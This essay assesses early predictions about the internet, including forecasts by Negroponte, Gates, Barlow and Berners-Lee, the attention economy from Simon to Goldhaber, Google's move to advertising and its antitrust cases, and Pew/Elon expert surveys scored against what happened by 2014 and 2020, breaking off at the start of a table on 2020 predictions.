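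Cerf did much worse at predicting a technical change. He thought IPv6, a new system of internet addresses, might reach 50 percent adoption in 1999, but two decades later only about a third of Google's users connected with it. People went online because they wanted to, but network operators had to pay for the new addresses and gained little from adopting them early.

Negroponte guessed that a billion people would be online by 2000. In *Prime Time Is My Time*, a chapter of his 1995 bestseller *Being Digital*, he estimated that the internet had 20 to 30 million users in 1994 and noted that the number of host computers was growing by more than 20 percent a quarter, which more than doubles the total in a year. If the number of users had also doubled every year, it would have reached a billion in about five years, so his guess was close to a simple extension of the trend.

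But the trend did not last. The number of users grew by roughly 55 percent a year, from about 25 million in late 1994 to 361 million in 2000. Negroponte had cited as evidence that hosts in Argentina, Iran, Peru and five other countries had more than doubled in a single quarter. This was weak support, since a country that goes from 50 hosts to 110 more than doubles its total but adds almost nothing to the world's. An interviewer asked him how a fifth of humanity could be online in five years when so many people could not afford basic necessities. The published interview, *Nicholas Negroponte*, contains no answer to the question.

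The world reached a billion users in about 2005, so the prediction is partly right. Negroponte made a similar mistake about computers. According to Elon University, Andy Grove, the chief executive of Intel, estimated that the industry would ship 100 million Pentium-style processors a year by 2000, and Negroponte told Wired that the figure would be 500 million. Manufacturers shipped about 135 million personal computers in 2000. In the same interview, Negroponte said that nobody had predicted how fast the internet would spread, and he may have overcorrected.

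### Pocket computers and middlemen

Gates published *The Road Ahead* in November 1995. Its most successful prediction was the "wallet PC", a pocket-sized computer that would handle messages, schedules and email, store hundreds of photographs and give directions using satellite positioning. Quartz points out that this is essentially a smartphone, described 12 years before the iPhone. Gates expected processors to keep getting smaller and cheaper as quickly as they had been. Forecasters in 1967 had done well on computers for the same reason. Gates was less accurate about appearance, as he thought future telephones would look much like those of 1995.

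Gates's main economic prediction was "friction-free capitalism". He argued that a network would let buyers and sellers find each other directly, compare prices and complete a sale, often with no other person involved. The network would be "the universal middleman". He was partly right, since travel agents and newspapers' classified advertisements lost much of their business. However, Amazon, Google and the companies that run app stores now stand between buyers and sellers, and some of them take a large share of each sale.

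Esther Dyson, a technology investor and publisher of an influential newsletter, expected this. She wrote that much of the money would go to "middlemen and trusted intermediaries" who selected and filtered goods, guaranteed that they were authentic or helped people use them. She reasoned that when anyone can publish or sell, "quality will be scarce and hard to recognize". Book and Frontani found no one else in their sample who thought that customers would prefer using middlemen. Gates was right that contacting a seller would cost almost nothing, but he paid too little attention to the work of choosing among thousands of sellers and deciding which to trust.

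Even modest forecasts of online shopping came true late. Dave Chalk, whom Book and Frontani describe as an industry expert, deliberately chose a low figure and predicted that 5 percent of retail purchases would be online by the end of the decade. In the United States the share was about 1 percent in 2000 and did not reach 5 percent until about 2011.

### Peace and the end of borders

The most ambitious promises concerned relations between countries. In *Being Global*, Negroponte wrote that worldwide access for children, poorer nations and people on the margins would bring "global understanding and peace". In 1995 he also wrote that "the nation-state may go away", according to Elon University, which preserved the remark. This second prediction is too vague to score, because "may" allows either outcome. The prediction of peace was wrong. The share of the world's population online rose from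 6.5 percent in 2000 to 43 percent in 2015, according to TechCentral, and is now well over half. Yet researchers at Uppsala University counted 61 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, more than in any other year since 1946.

openDemocracy's *Why has the Internet changed so little?* blames the way the forecasters reasoned. They started from the properties of the technology, such as low cost, global reach and two-way communication, and assumed that society would take on the same character. But in 2011 only about 15 percent of people understood English, the nearest thing to a common language online. The network also allowed racists to find one another. Stormfront, a white supremacist website, had more than 52,000 active users in 2005. The same essay allows that images of disasters and protests can spread quickly and create solidarity with strangers, so the effect was not all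 in one direction.

Negroponte has not changed his mind. *Being Digital* included warnings about privacy, crime and lost jobs, but in an interview for its 30th anniversary, Corporate Board Member's *MIT Media Lab Founder On 30 Years Of Being Digital*, he said that digital technology had brought "lots of people closer together". He said his predictions succeeded because much of what he described already existed in the laboratories around him, and that the president of MIT had told him how little in the book was new. This would help him predict devices and services, but not whether they would lead to world peace.

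John Perry Barlow made the boldest claim about governments. He wrote lyrics for the Grateful Dead and co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. He was more an advocate than a builder, but many builders admired him. In February 1996 he published *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* to protest a US law restricting indecent material online. He told governments that they had no sovereignty in cyberspace and no means of enforcement that people there had reason to fear. He wrote that China, Russia, Singapore, the United States and others were putting up "guard posts", but that these would work only briefly.

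Thirty years later, China blocks many of the world's most popular websites. openDemocracy describes how authoritarian governments license internet providers, filter out banned addresses, monitor users and frighten people into silence. The American law that had angered Barlow did lose its main restrictions on indecent material, but it was a branch of government, the Supreme Court, that struck them down in 1997.

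Barlow's prediction was wrong, and his mistake counts as foreseen but dismissed. In 1995 Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, wrote in Wired that foreign governments would look "quite unapologetically" for ways to control the internet once they understood its power. Barlow listed governments that were trying to do so, but he was sure they would fail.

### Publishing and community

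Berners-Lee wanted people to be as free to publish on the web as to read it. His first browser was also an editor, so readers could write and link pages in the same program. Mosaic could only display pages. Book and Frontani describe a disagreement between Mosaic's makers and Berners-Lee, who feared that pictures would clog the network and saw the web as a serious medium for exchanging ideas. Andreessen, one of Mosaic's developers, wanted something that ordinary people would enjoy. He went on to co-found Netscape, which released a commercial browser in October 1994 and had 1.1 million users within ten months.

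Publishing eventually became about as easy as reading, since anyone with a phone can post a message or a video. But the prediction was only partly right, because most people publish through a few companies that set the rules and decide how many others see the result. Freedom to publish also did not guarantee readers. openDemocracy reports that 79 percent of British internet users in 2008 had not read a blog in the previous three months. In 2010 the top 7 percent of American news sites received 80 percent of the traffic, and established news organisations ran most of those sites.

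In an open letter in 2017, Berners-Lee named three problems with the web: people had lost control of their personal data, misinformation spread too easily, and political advertising online needed to be more transparent. In 2018 he told Vanity Fair that the web had "failed instead of served humanity" in many places. He blamed its increasing centralisation, which he said its designers had not intended. Andreessen correctly predicted in 1995 that no single company would control everything on the internet, but several very large companies now control much of what people do there.

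Dyson predicted that businesses would provide online places for people to meet, much as shopping malls have cafes. She also expected every family to have its own mailing list. Social networks and family group chats have made both predictions largely true. The mall comparison also fits because a mall is private property whose owner makes money from visitors. At the time, builders said little about how the owners of online meeting places would do this. Book and Frontani found few references to advertising, and the best-known early warning about its influence on search engines came from Google's founders in 1998.

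| Prediction | Type | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 million people will be online by 2000 (Cerf) | Other | Right | The total was about 361 million |
| A billion people will be online by 2000 (Negroponte) | Other | Partly right | This took until about 2005 |
| In 2000, the internet will entertain more people than the television networks (Negroponte) | Use | Partly right | Streaming overtook traditional television in the US only in the 2020s |
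| Worldwide access will bring understanding and peace (Negroponte) | Social change | Wrong | Most people are online and wars continue |
| People will carry a pocket computer for messages, photographs and maps (Gates) | Use | Right | Smartphones do all of this |
| Buyers and sellers will deal directly, without middlemen (Gates) | Use plus social change | Partly right | Some old middlemen declined, but powerful new ones appeared |
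| Governments' controls on the internet will soon stop working (Barlow) | Social change | Wrong | China and other states still censor it effectively |
| Businesses will run online places where people socialise (Dyson) | Use | Right | Social networks do this for billions of people |
| Middlemen will collect much of the money (Dyson) | Use plus social change | Right | Online marketplaces and app stores do |
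| Everyone will publish as easily as they read (Berners-Lee) | Use | Partly right | Posting is easy, but a few companies control who sees it |

Berners-Lee's entry was both an aim and a forecast. The ten predictions are all famous and come from six famous people, so the proportion that were correct doesn't show how often builders in general were right.

### The doubters

Clifford Stoll, an astronomer known for tracking down a computer hacker, is the sceptic people quote most often. In 1995 he published a book, *Silicon Snake Oil*, and a Newsweek article against the internet. He argued that online shopping would fail because the internet had no salespeople and no trustworthy way to send money, and that his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the internet did in a month. The comparison may have been true in early 1995, but Amazon opened that July. Stoll assumed that the obstacles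 he saw would remain. He later admitted that of all his mistakes, "few have been as public as my 1995 howler".

Quartz counts three of Stoll's other claims as wrong: that no online database would replace the daily newspaper, that no CD-ROM could take the place of a good teacher, and that no computer network would change how government works. The claims about newspapers and government now look wrong, but the verdict on the teacher claim is too harsh, because nobody has replaced good teachers with CD-ROMs. Stoll was also right that much of the information online would be unreliable.

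Book and Frontani treat another doubter unfairly. They quote Michael Botein, writing in The New York Times in 1993, as saying that the United States was not ready for the internet. Their appendix shows that he was discussing a national fibre-optic network, which he thought was likely within 20 years but would be expensive and primitive if companies built it immediately. That was reasonable, given that in the late 1990s telephone companies laid far more fibre than they could use, and several went bankrupt.

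Marshall Van Alstyne and Erik Brynjolfsson, then both at MIT, gave the most careful warning about the web's social effects. In *Electronic Communities: Global Village or Cyberbalkans?* (1996), they built a mathematical model based on people's limited time and attention. Suppose someone can keep up with ten regular contacts. In a small town, few neighbours share all of this person's interests, so some of the ten will have different ones. On a network of millions, all ten can be like-minded, so greater connectivity can reduce the variety of people someone deals with.

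In the model, this outcome depends on what people want, because a person who enjoys variety can use the same network to find it. The two economists stated this condition, so later researchers could test their argument, which they could not do with Negroponte's "global social fabric". They have found that like-minded groups exist on many services, but that most users still see some opposing views. The warning was partly right, as was Baran's similar concern in 1969.

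The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in his 1980s essay "Mythinformation" that computers would mostly help people and organisations that were already powerful. In 1997 he criticised a 1994 manifesto by Dyson and three other writers, which opened with the claim that the central event of the 20th century was "the overthrow of matter" (quoted in Anderson, *Imagining the Internet*, 2005). Winner objected that such writing confused the freedom of individuals with the freedom of large companies. He was right that power would become concentrated, but it did not always go to those who had been powerful before. Google, Amazon and Facebook, for example, began as small companies.

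Other outsiders are less well remembered because their predictions were wrong. In 1993 The Washington Post's editorial page suggested that the information superhighway might be decades away. In 1995 the writer Kirkpatrick Sale bet Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired, $1,000 that industrial society would collapse by 2020 through financial ruin, war between rich and poor, and environmental disaster. The judge, who had edited books by both men, decided in Kelly's favour. Kelly also made mistaken predictions. According to openDemocracy, he introduced a 1999 article in Wired by saying that its readers, and everyone else, would soon be millionaires.

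Some of the best warnings also came from insiders. Mitch Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, feared networks that encouraged addiction to "electronic narcotics" while large corporations decided what people saw. In 1994 Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing, predicted "mouse potatoes", people who would ignore the best uses of the new medium because companies persuaded them to use it for entertainment and shopping.

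Stoll and the newspapers did worse than Cerf and Gates at predicting how quickly the internet would spread and what people would do with it. Other outsiders, such as Winner and Van Alstyne, seem to have done better on its social effects, but people reread their work because those effects became important. These cases therefore do not show that outsiders predicted better overall. A fairer test would have judges score a random sample of statements from Elon University's database with the names hidden. Someone would still have to decide again who counts as a builder, because the university's *Understanding Search Fields in the Early '90s Predictions Database* describes its categories of expertise as subjective, with only one other person checking each choice.

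### Kraut's two studies of loneliness

In 1995 Negroponte dismissed the fear that the internet would turn children into social invalids. According to Elon University, he cited evidence from people who taught with it that children who went online gained social skills. Robert Kraut, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, was about to test how going online affects people's relationships.

Kraut and his colleagues gave families in Pittsburgh a computer, a telephone line and free internet access. They recorded each person's internet use and surveyed them before they went online and again one to two years later. *Internet Paradox* (1998) reported on 169 people in 73 households. Heavier users talked less with their families, saw their social circles shrink slightly and became a little lonelier and more depressed. Kraut called this a paradox because people had mainly used the internet to communicate,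 which usually does them good.

The changes were small. The New York Times reported that each hour of weekly use went with an increase of about 0.4 percent on the loneliness scale. The study had no control group of families without internet access. Comparing each person's later answers with their earlier ones ruled out the possibility that heavy users had been lonelier from the start, but not the possibility that some other change in their lives, such as a teenager's friends moving away, had made them both lonelier and more likely to go online.

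Kraut and his colleagues then followed 208 of the original participants for three years and reported in *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002) that the link with loneliness had disappeared. They suggested that people had learned to use the internet better, or that it had become more useful as more of their friends and relatives joined. In a second sample, of 406 people who had recently bought a computer or a television, those who used the internet more generally did better socially.

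But in the second sample, sociable people and those with plenty of support did better if they used the internet more, while introverts and people with little support did worse. Licklider and Taylor had predicted that "the on-line individual" would be happier, and some of the 1990s critics had predicted isolation. Both had treated users as if they would all respond the same way.

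## Who foresaw that attention would be sold

Advertising pays for most of the search engines, social networks and video sites that people use without charge. Some builders thought about the economics of attention, although they said little about advertising in the mid-1990s. The basic idea had been in print since 1971, and the founders of Google described the dangers of advertising about two years before they began selling it.

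### Simon's rabbits

Herbert Simon, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978, wrote in a 1971 essay that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in the blog Conversable Economist, 2015). He argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, just as rabbits use up lettuce.

He added that recipients bear most of the cost. If a million people each spend half an hour reading a newspaper, they spend 500,000 hours in total, far longer than the staff took to write it. Simon suggested that his friends count their reading time as part of the cost of The New York Times. The result usually alarmed them, but not enough to make them cancel their subscriptions.

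Simon wanted designers to save people's attention. In *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, Caulfield (2018) retells one of his examples, about a foreign ministry whose teletype machines fell behind when there was a lot of news. The ministry replaced them with much faster printers, and apparently nobody asked whether the officials could read the extra dispatches. Simon's rule was that a new system helps only if it takes in more information than it gives out.

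Simon was thinking of organisations, which lose money when their staff waste time. A company that sells advertising makes money from the time its users spend, so it has the opposite incentive. Simon explained why attention would be valuable, but he did not predict in his essay who would sell it.

### Goldhaber's forecast

Michael Goldhaber, a former theoretical physicist, wrote *The Attention Economy* for a Harvard conference in January 1997. He argued that information could not be the basis of an online economy because there was too much of it. Attention was scarce, and everyone needed some. People who had it could also pass it on, as a speaker does by pointing to someone in the audience. Goldhaber expected attention to replace money as the main form of wealth, just as money had once replaced noble titles.

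He made the case again later that year in an essay for Wired, which RealKM reproduces. The first five predictions in the table come from the conference paper, where he expected them to come true "over the next decade or so". The others come from the Wired essay and have no date.

| Prediction | Type | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many more people will use the web to seek attention | Use | Right | More than a billion people were online by 2007, and blogs and social networks were popular |
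| Writers will add pictures, video and their own voices | Use | Right | Blogs, podcasts and YouTube made this common |
| Individuals will get attention without a company's help | Use | Partly right | They no longer need a publisher, but most need a platform |
| Companies will become temporary projects | Social change | Wrong | Large, permanent companies dominate the internet |
| People will find money less and less worth using | Social change | Wrong | Money is as important as it was |
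| Almost everyone will have a personal website | Use | Partly right | Billions of people have a social media profile, but few have their own site |
| Governments will have a smaller role | Social change | Wrong | They regulate the internet far more than they did in 1997 |
| The advertising industry will not exist in its present form, because money will be obsolete | Social change | Wrong | The industry changed a great deal, but it grew |
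| Competition for attention may leave people less time to think or to look after children | Social change | Too vague to score | "May" allows either outcome |

Goldhaber was good at predicting what people would do online but poor at predicting what would happen to money and institutions. His biggest mistake was to believe that "attention can't be bought". He argued that a speaker couldn't pay an audience to listen closely to the phone book. But advertisers can instead pay the owner of something the audience already wants to look at. Goldhaber came close to seeing this, since he knew that people with attention could pass it on, but he thought they would soon have little use for the money this would bring.

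Goldhaber was right that paying online was difficult in 1997. The internet had no built-in way to handle payments, and electronic money needed codes, passwords and firewalls that attention did not. He took this difficulty as a sign that money would fade away online. Instead, advertisers paid and users did not have to.

*Economics is dead. Long live economics!*, a commentary in the next issue of the journal First Monday, agreed that Goldhaber had something valuable to say about how people would trade online, but disputed his claim that the old economics no longer applied. In *The value of openness in an attention economy* (2006), Goldhaber still thought that the pursuit of money might become largely irrelevant.

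His reputation now rests on the predictions he got right. A 2021 New York Times profile, reposted by the New York Beacon, credits him with foreseeing online influencers, oversharing, more shameless politics and the internet's disruption of the advertising industry. It does not mention that he also thought money would be obsolete.

Builders could easily have come across Goldhaber's argument. Esther Dyson published an early version in her newsletter in 1992. In January 1997, Goldhaber spoke at Stanford University's digital libraries seminar, according to *Ramblings and thoughts from Jan. 14, 1997* (1997), an email by someone who attended. Stanford's digital library project was supporting two doctoral students, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, who were building a search engine, but that does not show that either of them heard him.

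### What Google's founders wrote in 1998

In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), Brin and Page started from the same problem as Simon, the scarcity of attention. Search indexes had grown enormously, but people still looked only at the first few tens of results. Brin and Page addressed this with PageRank, a formula that gives a page a high score if many pages link to it, or if a few high-scoring pages do.

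Brin and Page discussed how search engines make money in an appendix called "Advertising and Mixed Motives". Their prototype's top result for "cellular phone" was "The Effect of Cellular Phone Use Upon Driver Attention", a study that explained the risks of talking on a phone while driving. It came first because PageRank rated it as important. They wrote that a search engine which took money for phone advertisements would have trouble justifying this result to its advertisers. For this reason, and because of the history of other media, they expected search engines that depended on advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

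Brin and Page gave the example of OpenText, a search engine that had reportedly sold places at the top of its results. That caused an uproar, and OpenText did not survive as a search engine. But they thought the market would tolerate subtler bias, because even experts find search engines hard to evaluate. A search company could add a little to the scores of friendly companies and subtract a little from those of its competitors, and few people would notice.

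In another example, a major search engine did not return an airline's home page to people who typed in the airline's name, and the airline had bought an expensive advertisement linked to that name. A better search engine would have made the advertisement unnecessary and perhaps lost the revenue from it. Brin and Page inferred that the better a search engine is, the fewer advertisements its users need. They acknowledged that some advertisers would always pay, such as those with a genuinely new product.

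Commercial addresses had grown from 1.5 percent of web servers in 1993 to more than 60 percent in 1997. Search had recently become a business too, and search companies published few technical details. Brin and Page concluded that it was crucial to have a competitive search engine that was "transparent and in the academic realm".

### How Google came to sell advertising

Brin and Page first tried to license their technology and had little interest in starting a company, according to Google's history. David Filo, a founder of Yahoo, thought the technology was good but encouraged them to develop it themselves. The head of another large website told them that users didn't really care about search. The two students raised almost $1 million and opened Google in September 1998. In June 1999 they announced a funding round that included $25 million from two venture capital firms, both of which took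 board seats.

Google earned some money by providing search to other websites. In 2000 it began selling advertising, first through a sponsorship programme and then, from 23 October, through AdWords. AdWords let any business buy a text advertisement linked to particular search words. History of Information's *Google Launches AdWords* reproduces the launch announcement. The service began with about 350 advertisers, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AdWords Turns 15*.

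At first AdWords made little compared with the banner advertisements of the time. After the dot-com bubble burst, AdWords "became our life preserver", as Brin recalled in Google's *2008 Founders' Letter*. Google was profitable by late 2001. In February 2002, Google (2002) announced a version of AdWords in which advertisers paid only when someone clicked. They no longer had to pay for a mere chance of being noticed, which was all Goldhaber had said they could buy. Google's advertising revenue passed $62 billion in 2014.

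When Google sold shares to the public in 2004, its founders answered part of their own appendix by saying in the *Founders' IPO Letter* that Google did not accept payment for search results and labelled its advertisements clearly, like a well-run newspaper. This dealt with the OpenText problem but not the airline problem, because companies still commonly buy advertisements for searches on their own names, partly to keep competitors from appearing above them. Battelle returned to the appendix in *For What It's Worth*, a 2007 post on his blog about the search business, because he had noticed more and more advertisements in Google's results.

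### What the monopoly case found

In August 2024 a US federal court held that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for general search and for text advertisements in search results. Google had done so through exclusive contracts with browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *District Court Holds That Google Unlawfully Monopolizes Online Search* (2024).

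The court's findings about advertising mostly concerned harm to advertisers. According to extracts in the Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, the court found that Google had profitably raised the price of text advertisements well above the competitive level. It also found that the product had become worse for advertisers. They received less information about the searches that led people to their advertisements, and they could no longer opt out of keyword matching, in which Google decides which searches are close enough to the words an advertiser chose. JD Supra's summary describes a cycle in which a better search engine attracts more users, users attract advertisers, and the revenue pays for still more traffic.

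The judge thought that Google had the best search engine in the industry. But he also cited a 2020 Google study which found that the company would not lose search revenue if it made its results significantly worse. The study is good evidence that Google could have lowered quality without losing revenue, but it does not show that the company did so to sell advertisements.

A European case matches the appendix more closely. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for promoting its own shopping service in search results and demoting its rivals, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. Brin and Page's prediction was partly right. Google did favour a friendly service, its own, but it has not openly sold places in its unpaid results, and the advertisers the two men expected to benefit ended up paying too much.

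### Why advertising rewards extra time

The appendix was about which results people would see. It did not discuss services that try to keep people for longer, which became the main complaint about social networks and video sites. Their revenue follows a simple formula:

revenue = users × time per user × advertisements per minute × price per advertisement

Because the service is free, people pay nothing to stay longer. Another hour of use costs the company little and creates room for more advertisements. The company can earn more by increasing any of the four terms, but showing more advertisements per minute annoys people. Charging more for each advertisement usually requires better evidence that it works, which gives the company a reason to collect data about users.

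A company may be able to increase the time people spend on its service just by changing the design, such as by playing the next video automatically. It can test the change on some users and keep it if they stay longer. Companies call what these tests measure "engagement", which includes time spent, clicks, likes and comments. The inventors of the like button and endless scrolling later regretted some of the effects.

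The following example uses invented numbers. A service has 10 million daily users, who each spend 40 minutes a day on it and see one advertisement every two minutes. Advertisers pay half a cent per advertisement shown, so the service earns 10 cents per user per day. The company then introduces a design that increases the time people spend by 10 percent but irritates 2 percent of users so much that they leave. The last row shows what would happen if users paid a subscription of 10 cents a day instead.

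| | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 10 million | 9.8 million |
| Minutes per user per day | 40 | 44 |
| Advertisements per user per day | 20 | 22 |
| Daily revenue from advertising | $1,000,000 | $1,078,000 |
| Daily revenue from subscriptions | $1,000,000 | $980,000 |

The new design raises advertising revenue by 7.8 percent, although it would reduce subscription revenue by 2 percent. If the remaining users regret the extra four minutes, and each would pay 2 cents a day to have the old design back, together they lose $196,000 a day, two and a half times what the company gains. The formula does not include their loss, which affects revenue only if they leave. More than 9 percent of the original users would have to leave before the company was worse off (1 − 1/1.1 is about 0.09), and many will stay because their friends use the service.

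The example assumes that the price of an advertisement does not change. If people who stay longer are less attentive to advertisements, advertisers will offer less, and a fall in price of just over 7 percent would cancel the gain. Subscription companies also have some reason to encourage habits, because frequent users are less likely to cancel. Extra time isn't always bad for users, who may stay longer because the service has improved, but the company's revenue looks the same whether or not the extra time is good for them.

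The formula fits search less well. People usually want to leave a search engine quickly, so its revenue depends on the number of searches and clicks, not on how long they stay.

### Zuckerman's apology

Ethan Zuckerman helped to invent the pop-up advertisement in the 1990s while working for Tripod, a company that hosted people's personal web pages. He apologised for it in The Atlantic in 2014, and called advertising "the original sin of the Web". In his explanation, quoted in First Things' *AdWorld Wide Web*, investors funded Tripod because of its advertising business model, and another company bought it because it analysed users' pages to target advertisements. The pop-up linked an advertisement to a user's page without placing it on the page.

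Zuckerman's deeper complaint was about surveillance. Magazine advertisers know about readers only in aggregate, whereas an online company can build a profile of each person. In a radio interview transcribed in Milwaukee Public Media's *Pop-Up Ad Man 'Fesses To An Internet 'Sin'* (2014), he said that investors made this worse, because a new company that planned to make its money from advertising had to convince them it would find out even more about its users than Facebook did.

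Zuckerman described the outcome as unintentional, in a passage Rosenberg (2014) quotes in *20 years is plenty*. He thought there had been alternatives, such as subscriptions, payments of a fraction of a cent per article, and donations. When the interviewer asked whether companies that charged their users would still want to investigate them, he replied that the pressure would be somewhat different and that some regulation would probably be necessary too.

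### Blindness or need

The evidence that Google's founders saw the problem but needed the money is much stronger than the evidence that they failed to see it. They had published the warning themselves. They tried to license their technology before they started a company, took money from investors who would expect a return, and relied on advertising to survive the dot-com crash. Under the scoring rule, the bias they predicted counts as foreseen but overridden by business needs.

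They also seem to have persuaded themselves that their own advertising would be different. In the 2008 letter, Brin wrote that "we always believed" an advertising system could improve the quality of search pages. This is hard to reconcile with the appendix, although the appendix did allow for useful advertisements. Short, relevant and clearly labelled advertisements were better than most of what the web offered in 2000. The founders may sincerely have thought they had solved the problem, but they had solved only the most obvious part of it.

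The first explanation fits Zuckerman and Tripod better. He knew he was selling advertising, but by his account he did not foresee that it would make constant surveillance normal. This is one man's recollection, nearly twenty years later, and other founders may have understood more.

The effects of competing for people's time were also foreseeable. Mitch Kapor had warned of networks that encouraged addiction, and Goldhaber had worried that people would neglect their children, though neither gave the mechanism in the formula.

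Advertising also has a serious defence. Brin argued in 2008 that it allowed a child in an internet cafe in a poor country to use the same tools as the richest person in the world. Google had hundreds of millions of daily users by then, and many of them could not have paid. Even the $5 a year that Zuckerman said he would happily pay for Twitter is more than two days' income for someone living on $2 a day, who may also have no bank card. Advertisers pay more to reach rich people, so rich users in effect subsidise poor ones. OpenAI also cited wider access when it brought advertising to ChatGPT in 2026. Website owners benefited too, earning more than $5 billion in 2008 from Google's programme for placing advertisements on their sites.

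Digital Tonto, a business blog, went further in a reply to Zuckerman, arguing that online advertising thrives because people prefer it to the alternatives. People usually choose a free service over a paid one, but they have seldom been able to choose between two free services that differ only in how much they record about their users or how hard they try to keep those users there. Magazines and broadcasters sold advertising for decades without profiling each reader or listener, so the need to keep a service free does not by itself justify profiling its users.

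## What internet experts forecast for 2014 and 2020

In autumn 2004, the Pew Internet & American Life Project and Elon University asked 1,286 people what the internet would do to society by 2014. *The Future of the Internet* (Fox, Anderson and Rainie, 2005) reports their answers. Everyone judged the same dated predictions, so the results show how many people disagreed. The collections of predictions from the early 1990s can't show this because they contain only what quotable people chose to say.

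The 1,286 respondents were not a random sample. Fox and colleagues emailed just under 1,000 people, including as many of the 200 "Internet figures" on Elon's earlier list as they could reach, and asked them to forward the invitation. About half of the respondents were "internet pioneers", which here means people who were online before 1993, whether or not they helped build the internet.

Some builders took part, including Vint Cerf and Bob Metcalfe, who invented Ethernet, a way of connecting computers within a building. But the published percentages combine the builders' answers with those of professors, consultants and journalists, so they show what well-informed people expected, which may differ from what builders expected.

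### The predictions for 2014

Respondents could agree with a prediction, disagree, or challenge it by objecting to its wording or assumptions. According to Elon University's *The Story Behind the 2004 Survey Questions*, the researchers put several claims into most predictions to provoke discussion. This annoyed some respondents, including one who asked how to answer if he thought that A would happen and cause B, but that B would not cause C. Because most predictions combine several claims, "partly right" is also a common mark.

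The first table covers technology and its use. Between 16 and 20 percent of respondents skipped each of these questions. Most of the predictions concern Americans, so the marks rely mainly on what happened in the United States.

| Prediction for 2014 | Agreed | Disagreed | Challenged | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one devastating attack will hit the information network or the power grid | 66% | 11% | 7% | Too vague to score | Attacks were common, but people disagree about what "devastating" means |
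| Most students will spend part of the school day in virtual classes | 57% | 18% | 9% | Wrong | About a quarter of US college students took an online course, and few schoolchildren did |
| Independent artists' work will circulate freely online and attract wide attention | 54% | 18% | 9% | Right | Amateur videos and music reached huge audiences |
| All media will stream over the internet, and computers will replace the television at the centre of the home | 53% | 18% | 10% | Partly right | Streaming was popular, but traditional television still took up most viewing time |
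| 90 percent of Americans will have a much faster connection at home | 52% | 20% | 8% | Wrong | About 70 percent of adults had broadband at home |
| Most users will still find it easy to copy and share digital products anonymously | 50% | 23% | 10% | Partly right | Copying was easy, but copyright owners could trace many users |
| Americans will cast most of their votes online, and turnout will rise | 32% | 35% | 15% | Wrong | Hardly anyone could vote online, and turnout in 2014 was the lowest in a midterm since 1942 |

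The second table covers social effects.

| Prediction for 2014 | Agreed | Disagreed | Challenged | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networked devices will allow more surveillance by governments and businesses, and more arrests | 59% | 15% | 8% | Right | Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks revealed mass surveillance, and police routinely used phone records |
| Telework and home-schooling will blur work and leisure and sharply alter family life | 56% | 17% | 9% | Partly right | Phones brought work home, but few families took up either practice full-time |
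| Extremist groups will solidify and grow | 48% | 22% | 11% | Partly right | Islamic State recruited thousands of foreigners, partly online, but the US had about as many hate groups as in 2004 |
| Civic involvement will increase substantially | 42% | 29% | 13% | Wrong | The share of Americans who volunteered fell from about 29 to 25 percent |
| Online medical resources will substantially reduce costs, errors and other problems in health care | 39% | 30% | 11% | Wrong | Health care took up a larger share of the US economy than in 2004 |
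| People will have much larger social networks, which will raise trust in society | 39% | 20% | 27% | Partly right | People had more contacts online, but Americans did not trust each other more |
| Most people will filter out opposing views, which will polarise politics | 32% | 37% | 13% | Partly right | US politics became more polarised, but most people still saw some opposing views online |

The experts again overestimated how quickly the internet would change education. When Elon University's *The 2004 Survey* asked where the internet had fallen short since 1994, respondents repeatedly named education. Gary Bachula of Internet2, a university networking group, said he had underestimated how strongly institutions would resist change. Yet most respondents expected virtual classes to become normal within another ten years. Bachula himself thought an "avalanche" would follow once one or more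 of the older universities moved aggressively into online teaching.

Respondents did better on surveillance, although their reasons varied. Susan Crawford, a law professor, expected private companies to do most of it and to use the results "to market to us in ever-more-personalized ways". She was right about the marketing, but she did not expect companies to hand their data to governments. Snowden's documents showed that American technology companies had been doing so under legal orders. *The internet's turbulent next decade* (Rainie and Anderson, 2014) reported that experts surveyed that winter feared such revelations would make trust "evaporate".

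Respondents challenged the prediction about trust more than any other. In 2004 "social networks" still meant a person's circle of contacts, since Facebook was only a few months old and open only to students. Many respondents agreed that these circles would grow but denied that trust would grow with them. One argued that the internet would also bring more spam, fraud and rumours. These responses were more cautious than most of the comments Elon's students had collected from the early 1990s, which had leaned towards agreement.

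The respondents split evenly on civic involvement, with 42 percent agreeing with the prediction and 42 percent disagreeing with it or challenging it. Ken Jarboe, who ran a small think tank in Washington, thought the internet would make participation easier but that people would still have only 24 hours in a day. Simon had made much the same point about attention in 1971.

Half the respondents rejected the prediction about filtering and polarisation. They had some evidence, as a Pew study published that October had found that internet users were not shutting themselves off from opposing arguments. But Rich Jaroslovsky of Bloomberg News thought the internet had already contributed to polarisation by making it easier for people to find views they shared and avoid others. Politics did become more polarised, but experiments have since produced mixed results on how much of that online services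 caused.

Metcalfe's forecasts were much bolder than the average respondent's. He wrote that over the next decade governments would tend toward democracy, people would stop moving to cities, and the internet would replace schools. All three were wrong. Freedom House has recorded a decline in political freedom around the world every year since 2006, cities kept growing, and children still attend school. His forecast that video blogs would replace television channels was partly right. These are only one builder's forecasts, but they show why it matters that the survey's percentages combine builders with other respondents.

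### The predictions for 2020

Pew and Elon asked about the year 2020 in four later surveys between 2005 and 2011. At the end of 2020, Vogels, Rainie and Anderson (2020) revisited eight of the topics in *Predicting the Internet*. One topic, virtual and augmented reality, combined two predictions, so there are nine predictions to score.

| Prediction for 2020 | Kind | Survey | Experts' answer | Mark | Reason |
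|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people in technologically advanced places will be more productive in virtual reality than in the real world, and many will become addicted | Use | 2005–06 | 56% agreed | Wrong | Virtual reality remained a niche product |
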